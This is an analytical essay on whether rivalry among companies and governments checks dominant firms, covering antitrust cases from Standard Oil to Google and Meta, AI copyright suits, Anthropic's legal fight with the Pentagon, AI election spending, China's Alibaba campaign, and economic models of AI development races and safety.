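In the mid-1990s Netscape sold the leading web browser, and Sun Microsystems had created Java, a language for writing programs that could run on many kinds of computer. Both products threatened Microsoft, because people who worked in a browser or in Java programs would need Windows less. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows, pressed computer makers not to promote Netscape's, and distributed a version of Java that worked properly only on Windows. Netscape, which wanted computer makers to be free to offer its browser, complained to the Justice Department. Sun wanted Java to stay the same on every system.

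The federal government and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Executives from Netscape, Sun, Apple and Intel gave testimony that an outside investigator would have struggled to assemble. The trial moved quickly, and Kauper says it was modeled on Greene's handling of the AT&T case. In June 2000 the judge ordered Microsoft split into two companies. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but overturned the break-up order. A settlement in November 2001 required Microsoft to let computer makers display competing software and to give other developers the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows.

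The case ended too late to help Netscape, which had sold itself to AOL in 1999. AOL's parent company later accepted $750 million from Microsoft to end its own lawsuit, and Sun accepted nearly $2 billion. The benefit to the public is harder to measure than in the AT&T case. The settlement did not break up Microsoft, and the collapse of internet shares cut investment in software during the same years, so a comparison group is difficult to find. Defenders of the case often say that fear of another lawsuit stopped Microsoft from using its browser to steer people away from Google in its early years. They may be right, but we can't observe what Microsoft would have done without the case.

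Microsoft later used the same tactic against Google, filing a complaint with the European Commission, the European Union's competition authority, in 2011. Google filed one against Microsoft within a year. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes Microsoft as once among the most active lobbyists for an investigation of Google's search business. Microsoft also helped fund a group that assisted smaller companies with their own complaints.

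In April 2016, two days after the European Commission brought new charges over Google's Android phone software, Microsoft and Google agreed to withdraw their complaints against each other. *Microsoft and Google Say They’ll Play Nice With Each Other* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that both companies confirmed the agreement covered the United States as well as other countries. They had already settled a long dispute over patents. Microsoft said its "legal priorities" had changed, and nothing suggests that Google had become less dominant in the meantime.

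The commission went ahead without Microsoft and fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 and €4.3 billion in 2018. By then it had its own evidence and the authority to continue, so losing a complainant mattered little. A truce would do more damage if it came before officials had opened a case, because nobody outside the companies would know what the complaint might have contained.

### When new competitors help the defence

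The federal government sued Google in 2020 over its payments to Apple, Mozilla and others for making Google the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified against Google in 2023, so the truce had not silenced Microsoft permanently. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising.

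The market had changed by the time the judge had to choose a remedy. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) notes that generative AI had barely figured in the case at the start. At the 2025 remedies hearing, an OpenAI executive testified that Google had refused to supply search results for ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale.

In September 2025 Mehta declined to order a break-up of Google. He required the company to share some search data and supply results to qualified competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. According to PPC Land, part of his reasoning was that generative AI might transform search, since tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they once got from search engines. OpenAI was therefore both a company that wanted access to Google's assets and a reason to believe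 that Google could be beaten without a break-up. Mehta also extended the limits on Google's contracts to its AI apps, to stop it from shutting rivals out of the AI market in the same way. The judgment lasts six years.

Both sides appealed. Google says it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla thought its search engine was the best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The states want to ban Google's payments for default status, arguing that it can otherwise use the profits of past misconduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), a brief from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that Google is already using such payments to dominate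 AI. The group's worry about distribution is reasonable, but "dominate" is hard to square with how much Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The appeals were still pending in early December 2026. If the court had accepted the date both sides proposed, it was due to hear arguments within days.

Meta benefited even more from the presence of other giants. The FTC sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. To prove a monopoly, a plaintiff must first persuade the court which products belong to the market. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta has few large competitors. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg included TikTok and Google's YouTube in the market and ruled that Meta had no monopoly. Courts usually measure market share by revenue, but Steptoe, another law firm, notes that Boasberg accepted the time people spent on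 each app, a measure Meta had used.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the lawsuit began, not at trial five years later (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If courts assess monopoly power as of the trial date, any company in a fast-changing industry can gain a lot from delay. But a court that ignored later changes might break up a company that competition had already weakened.

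Meta told the appeals court that posts from friends make up less than 15 per cent of what people see in Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The figures support the claim that Meta now competes with TikTok for viewers, and suggest that this competition pushed Meta to make its products more like TikTok's. People who wanted a better place to talk to their friends had no obvious new option.

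### How long the remedy takes

The table gives the time from the government's lawsuit to the first outcome that settled the case, or that will settle it unless an appeal succeeds.

| Case | Lawsuit | Outcome | Time | Break-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | 1911, Supreme Court ruling | About 4½ years | Yes |
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982, settlement | About 7 years | Yes, completed in 1984 |
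| Microsoft | 1998 | 2001, settlement | About 3½ years | Ordered, then overturned |
| Google Search | 2020 | 2025, judgment under appeal | About 5 years | Refused |
| Meta | 2020 | 2025, dismissal under appeal | About 5 years | Refused, as no violation was found |

These figures understate the delay, because the harm begins long before the lawsuit. The independent refiners were complaining in 1872, and the FTC sued Meta eight years after the company bought Instagram. OpenAI lost its early lead in AI in less time than the fastest case in the table took. A court might well rule after an AI company had lost its lead, or after the lead had become too large for the remedy to matter.

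Break-ups have also become rare. AT&T's was the only one in a century that American enforcers won under the Sherman Act's section on monopolies, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. In September 2026 a judge in Virginia refused to split up Google's advertising technology business. That left federal enforcers with no wins in three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

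The AT&T remedy had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in AI. The bottleneck, the local telephone line, was obvious, and AT&T already ran its local companies as separate units. A frontier developer's power comes from a mix of talent, computing capacity and unreleased models, and its most important suppliers are other companies. A court could order Google to sell its AI laboratory, but that would create one more frontier developer with strong incentives to race.

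Early in most of these cases, a competitor noticed the harm, kept the records and paid lawyers to explain a technical industry to officials who didn't understand it. But competitors wanted access or money, and several stopped fighting when they got it. Only a court or regulator could compel a dominant company to change, and a court could do so even after the original victim had been sold or gone out of business.

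### Do rivals misuse the law?

Critics of these cases argue that competitors are the wrong people to listen to. A company suffers just as much when a rival cuts prices or builds a better product as when the rival excludes it unfairly, so it will complain either way. Suing may cost less than improving its own product, and the prospect of triple damages makes suing more tempting. Even a weak complaint can occupy a rival's managers for years. A successful company that expects this may compete less hard, which protects its competitors but harms its customers.

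The complaints that Microsoft and Google filed against each other fit this account. Techdirt's *Just After EU Goes After Google For Antitrust, Microsoft Agrees To Drop* (2016) dismissed both as overblown and suggested that Microsoft, after years of fighting European regulators, wanted Google to go through the same ordeal. Standard Oil's defenders point out that kerosene became much cheaper while the company dominated the industry, which would be surprising if all it did was shut out rivals.

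The government's case against IBM is a better example of the burden of antitrust litigation. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration, and dropped the case thirteen years later, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. One of the department's lawyers told Kauper that the case was "not a trial but an institution". Kauper, who had chosen to take it to trial, came to think that Baxter was right to end it.

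The AT&T evidence is difficult for these critics to explain. If MCI and the equipment makers had only been using the law to hold back a better company, invention should have fallen once they succeeded. It rose, mostly through the work of companies that AT&T had been able to keep out, and Bell's own best research held up. Courts also reject bad cases, as Boasberg believed he was doing with the FTC's. It makes sense for officials to treat a rival's complaint as a lead to investigate. They can ask whether customers lost a choice they wanted, and check the answer with people who have nothing to gain. The Defense Department skipped that check when it looked into the effects of breaking up AT&T, because it asked hardly anyone but AT&T.

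## Have fights among media companies, AI developers and governments protected the public?

The competitors in those antitrust cases mostly wanted a share of a dominant company's market. Media companies and governments want other things from AI developers, such as payment or obedience. A newspaper should be a better check than another developer because it isn't in the race. But conflicts of interest protect the public only if each side can hurt the other, a court or other body can bind the loser, and the public shares in the benefits.

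### The blackout of 2012

Film studios and record companies were fighting technology companies over copyright long before generative AI. In 2011 they backed two bills in Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), aimed at foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. The bills would have let courts order American search engines to drop links to those sites and payment companies to stop processing their payments. Technology companies did not want to enforce copyright for Hollywood, and free-speech groups feared that the orders would also censor lawful sites. On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day, while Google covered its logo with a black box and collected millions of signatures against the bills. Two days later congressional leaders shelved both bills.

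This fight met all the conditions. The two industries wanted opposite things and could both afford lobbyists, Congress could settle the dispute, and internet users kept access to sites that a poorly targeted order might have blocked. But users won because their interests happened to match Google's, and because opponents could stop the bill without agreeing on a replacement. With AI, the same person may want writers to earn a living and also want a cheap chatbot trained on everything.

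### Paying for the books

US copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copier has given the work a different purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Most American lawsuits over AI training depend on how judges apply fair use.

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the training was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and Alsup ordered a trial over those. Facing possible damages of up to $150,000 a book, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The payment came to about $3,000 a book for some 480,000 books, before legal fees.

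Many authors have to share that money with their publishers, and authors whose books were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time got nothing. Alsup's ruling helps authors much less than the money does. Under it, a developer that buys a second-hand novel, scans it and trains on it owes the novelist nothing, and because the parties settled, no appeals court will review the ruling.

Two days later Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors with better evidence should often win. He thought AI could flood the market with competing books and so reduce sales of the originals, an argument known as market dilution.

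Anthropic's payment equalled about a third of its revenue for 2025, but less than 2 per cent of what it raised in its share sale a year later. The sum is probably large enough to deter other developers from using pirate libraries, but it did not stop Anthropic from growing.

### The New York Times and its opponents

The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft could produce a broader rule. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and the news publishers in the litigation now claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If a court counted each as a separate work and awarded the usual legal minimum of $750, damages would total $8.1 billion. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment (a decision without a trial).

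The New York Times can afford a long legal fight. It spent nearly $11 million on AI litigation in 2024, and Amazon has since agreed to pay the newspaper a reported $20 million to $25 million a year to license its articles.

On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported fair use, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". OpenAI chose the excerpts and mentioned no brief that supported the publishers, but some of its supporters have their own reasons to defend fair use. The American Council of the Blind and two library associations signed one brief, along with technology trade groups. Fair use has protected libraries that scan books for blind readers, so the council and the library associations could lose from a narrow ruling even if they don't care about OpenAI. Another supporter, Khosla Ventures, has a more obvious motive because it was an early investor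 in the company.

The US government also sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The administration wants American companies to lead in AI, so it is not a neutral adviser on what those companies owe to newspapers, though the judge can disagree with it. The news organisations answer that developers want to copy entire articles freely, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

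The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks that training ChatGPT was probably lawful, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably isn't. That distinction would suit Wikipedia, which gives its text away but needs visitors. It might also suit readers, since a chatbot can fetch a page only if someone had a reason to write it.

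The dispute has already reduced the privacy of ChatGPT's users, whose conversations supplied much of the evidence even though the users are not parties to the case. In 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and later to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

### Do licences favour the richest developers?

Film studios have both sued AI companies and made deals with them. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a small company whose software makes images from written descriptions, because it would draw their characters on request. Six months later, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora. Had it gone ahead, Disney would have had a reason to object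 to OpenAI's copying as a copyright owner and a reason to keep quiet about it as an investor. Google has similarly conflicting interests in Anthropic. The Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, complained that the Disney deal gave away the value of its members' work. Studios usually own the copyright in what screenwriters write for them, so Disney did not need the writers' consent.

Licences might also protect the leading developers from competition by smaller ones. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A developer with $730 billion of computing contracts can easily afford $50 million a year for news, but a start-up can't.

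Start-ups also find lawsuits harder to survive. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the leading legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copying Westlaw's summaries of court rulings to train a legal search tool. Ross shut down its business in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but kept fighting the case. In 2025 a judge rejected its main fair-use defence, partly because the tool competed directly with Westlaw.

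Licences, though, add little to the barrier to building frontier models, because anyone who can't afford $50 million for news can't afford the computing needed to train a leading model either. The burden falls more on developers of specialised tools and smaller open-weight models, which do most to give customers an alternative. OpenAI quoted briefs in favour of fair use from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, and others.

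A small developer can sometimes get a licence too, because a copyright owner may prefer working with the developer to bankrupting it in court. Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to launch a licensed service with it. The settlement also hurt Udio's customers, because the company then stopped them from downloading the songs they had made.

If courts decide that training is fair use, small developers can copy as freely as rich ones, but authors have little to bargain with. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by letting any developer train on published works for a fee that rises with its revenue. American law similarly lets online radio stations play recordings at official rates without negotiating with each record company. The judge in the case between the Times and OpenAI can't create such a scheme and has to decide whether the copying was legal.

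### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government is at most an outsider with a stake in the outcome of the copyright suits, but in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, it was both Anthropic's customer and the authority that could punish the company.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human control. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow these terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it down.

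In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to national security and essential to it.

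Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defence. Congress had created the supply-chain label to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

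Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First decision | 26 March: judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
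| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it, 2–1 |
| Next step | Permanent order against the government | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had justified its three actions with a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but the day after the formal designation he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

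The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In refusing to suspend the second designation, they weighed one company's financial loss against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September the majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

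Michael responded to the San Francisco ruling by saying that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. He was right about the label, because the second designation remained in force. Anthropic argues that if the Washington decision stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

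The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a private company takes away some of that decision when it reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates. These concerns are a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's orders allowed, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

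### Who did the checking?

Rivalry between developers mostly helped the Pentagon. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI signed its own deal, which Nolan describes as seemingly on the terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, and it added wording on domestic surveillance after critics objected. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

Customers normally benefit from being able to switch suppliers, but here the Pentagon objected to a safety limit. Its access to other suppliers may have spared Anthropic from compulsion under the Defense Production Act, but it also meant that Anthropic could not keep AI out of the uses it objected to by refusing to sell.

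Employees of the rival companies acted quite differently from their employers. Lin counted 38 AI workers from OpenAI and Google who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Nearly 900 employees of the same two companies signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the two disputed uses. If every developer had refused, the Pentagon would have had no other developer to switch to.

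Pressure inside a single company is less effective. In 2018 staff protests helped persuade Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

Microsoft also supported Anthropic, for more commercial reasons. It is a large military contractor and one of Anthropic's partners, and the ban threatened products it was already selling. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) report in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* that Microsoft asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement that would set no wider precedent. That would have protected Microsoft's business, but the next company that refused the Pentagon would have had no ruling to rely on.

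Lin used the briefs from AI workers and trade associations as evidence that the government's actions would frighten others into silence. Their support helped, but only the court could order agencies to stop. Before it did, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

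Anthropic expected the full ban to cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The company survived partly because of the March injunction and partly because the government still wanted its products. In April Anthropic offered its new Mythos model to government agencies for cybersecurity, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic could resist the state partly because it was near the front of the AI race, and a developer that had slowed down might have had less to bargain with.

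If Lin's ruling stands, other government contractors will find it easier to criticise the government. The public has gained no limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can still buy a model from a company that sets no such limits. Congress could impose the same limits on every supplier.

### Rival money in elections

AI companies and their investors are also spending heavily on congressional elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants one national set of AI rules to replace state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which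 supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees, mostly for state elections.

Anthropic's gift was only about a sixth of Leading the Future's total, but the split still matters because the gift gave legislators who want to regulate AI a wealthy ally that understands the technology.

Voters learn less about AI from this contest than one might hope, because groups trying to win a seat advertise on whatever issues move voters, and AI safety may not be one of them. One of Leading the Future's main targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. But a committee affiliated with the group attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

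In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her Democratic primary in March 2026. The money could have decided such a close race, but she was also the incumbent, and her opponent attacked her over the AI money. This result alone can't show what the spending achieved.

Both camps also rely on people who build frontier AI or invest in it. The camps disagree about safety rules, so each has a reason to fund candidates the other dislikes. Neither would have the same reason to spend against the other over a policy that would hurt all their backers, such as a much higher tax on AI profits.

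### China's campaign against Alibaba

The Chinese government defeated its technology companies far more thoroughly than the Pentagon defeated Anthropic. By 2020 Alibaba dominated online shopping in China, and its affiliate Ant Group ran the Alipay payment service and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. That October Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before it was due to be completed. The sale was expected to raise more than $34 billion. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants on its site from selling through competitors. Alibaba accepted the fine and thanked the regulators. Ma later gave up control of Ant.

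Parts of the public gained, including merchants, who became freer to sell on several sites. That also helped Alibaba's competitors. Chinese regulators had good reason to worry about Ant, which kept on its own books only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged and left most of the risk to banks. American courts took far longer to deal with Google's exclusive arrangements.

But the campaign moved power from companies to the state without creating any new check on the state. The government was far stronger than the companies it opposed. Unlike Anthropic, which took its complaint to Lin, Alibaba had no court independent of the Communist Party to turn to. State-linked investors also took small stakes with special rights in Alibaba's subsidiaries. The benefits to merchants and borrowers lasted only as long as officials chose to provide them.

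China's leaders eased the pressure when they wanted growth and advanced technology more than to discipline Alibaba. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping included Ma in a meeting with business leaders. A week later Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

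## Why would rivalry make developers faster and less careful?

Once back in favour, Alibaba promised to spend heavily on AI. Companies competing to develop AI all have some reason to hurry. The strength of that reason depends on how much they expect to gain by coming first and how much danger they think they are adding. Outsiders can't measure either, so economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to work out which beliefs would lead a sensible company to cut corners, though the models can't prove that a particular company is doing so.

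### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability, meaning its skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

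Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than the one point a team can gain by abandoning safety altogether. If μ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team nearly always wins.

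Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

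s = μ / (ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a team at that level cuts safety by 0.01, it gains 0.005 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from a higher risk of disaster. If two more teams join, a team making the same cut still gains 0.005 but loses only 0.0025, because it expects to win only a quarter of the time and so has less to lose from a disaster. The four teams keep cutting until safety reaches one quarter, and the risk is 75 per cent.

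Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams. If e falls to one half, a race between two teams becomes completely safe, and the risk with four teams falls to 50 per cent. In this model, Google's shares in Anthropic would count as lower enmity, since Google gains something if Anthropic wins. The stake may therefore give Google less reason to race, though it also makes Google a less reliable critic of Anthropic.

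### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are less careful when they can see how their rivals are doing. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = ½ | 4 teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 67% | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 80% | 42% | 61% |

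When every capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70 per cent risk. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average risk with two teams is 67 per cent. With four teams, the best is on average only a fifth ahead of the second best. Teams can't react to a close race if they can't see how close it is.

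A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. Extra competitors help only in this case, and only when skill counts for a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak team will win by gambling. With μ at 5 and e at one half, the formula gives a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the danger of public information to an extreme assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They modeled a race between two teams in which luck also plays a part. Teams that learn they are close in capability cut safety, while teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks. The first effect is larger when a tiny lead decides the race, which makes publicity dangerous. When a small lead matters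 less, publicity usually makes everyone safer.

### Racing for something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI ends in catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

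They also find that firms race even when the market exceeds a critical size, above which AGI is so dangerous that its expected value is negative. In smaller markets, achieving AGI is worth more to a firm, on average, than it costs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm that builds a successful AGI gains 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Even a firm certain to win would expect 8 minus 20, or −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while others continue still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −20. If it stays in with a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects −18. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate".

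This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives companies an honest reason to ask for rules on their own industry, even if a particular rule would also protect them from new competitors.

Extra resources, such as more computing power, always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Extra resources make AGI less dangerous when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but more dangerous when the market is crowded. A limit on chips could therefore help in an industry with many developers and do harm in one with few. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support, which is nearly the opposite of what antitrust enforcers usually want.

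### The prize and the unpaid hazard

A developer that speeds up is more likely to win the prize, but it also puts its rivals at risk without bearing their losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two effects separately. The model follows three developers from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, spends 5 per cent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

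Delay helps because safety knowledge grows each month, so developers understand more by the time they reach the dangerous levels. But it also means the world spends longer with each generation of risky models. In Gan's main case the benefit is larger, and the question is how much danger an extra month must remove before a developer will accept the delay.

If the three developers decided together, they would weigh the danger only against their impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. They would accept any month of delay that reduced the total hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least that much. A developer deciding alone counts the loss of its own business in a catastrophe but not the loss of its two rivals' businesses. Because it counts only a third of the damage, it requires three times the hazard reduction, or 0.75 per cent. A month's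 delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the reduction it requires. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times what the group would require.

The racing developer's requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is monthly impatience, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (here one half), and κ measures how much a head start counts. With Gan's value of 0.075 for κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

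The table shows what happens when Gan removes each pressure. The 37-month figure in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.

| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed, hazard partly unpaid | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize remains, each developer counts the full hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
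| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if it is done after developers stop ignoring part of the damage. The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage is three times as responsive to every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference.

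Gan's common rule is close to a halt. Developers would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on more capable models, and they would make progress only because total computing power keeps doubling. A government that could get only a year's delay would still face a 47 per cent risk.

### One careful developer, or none ahead

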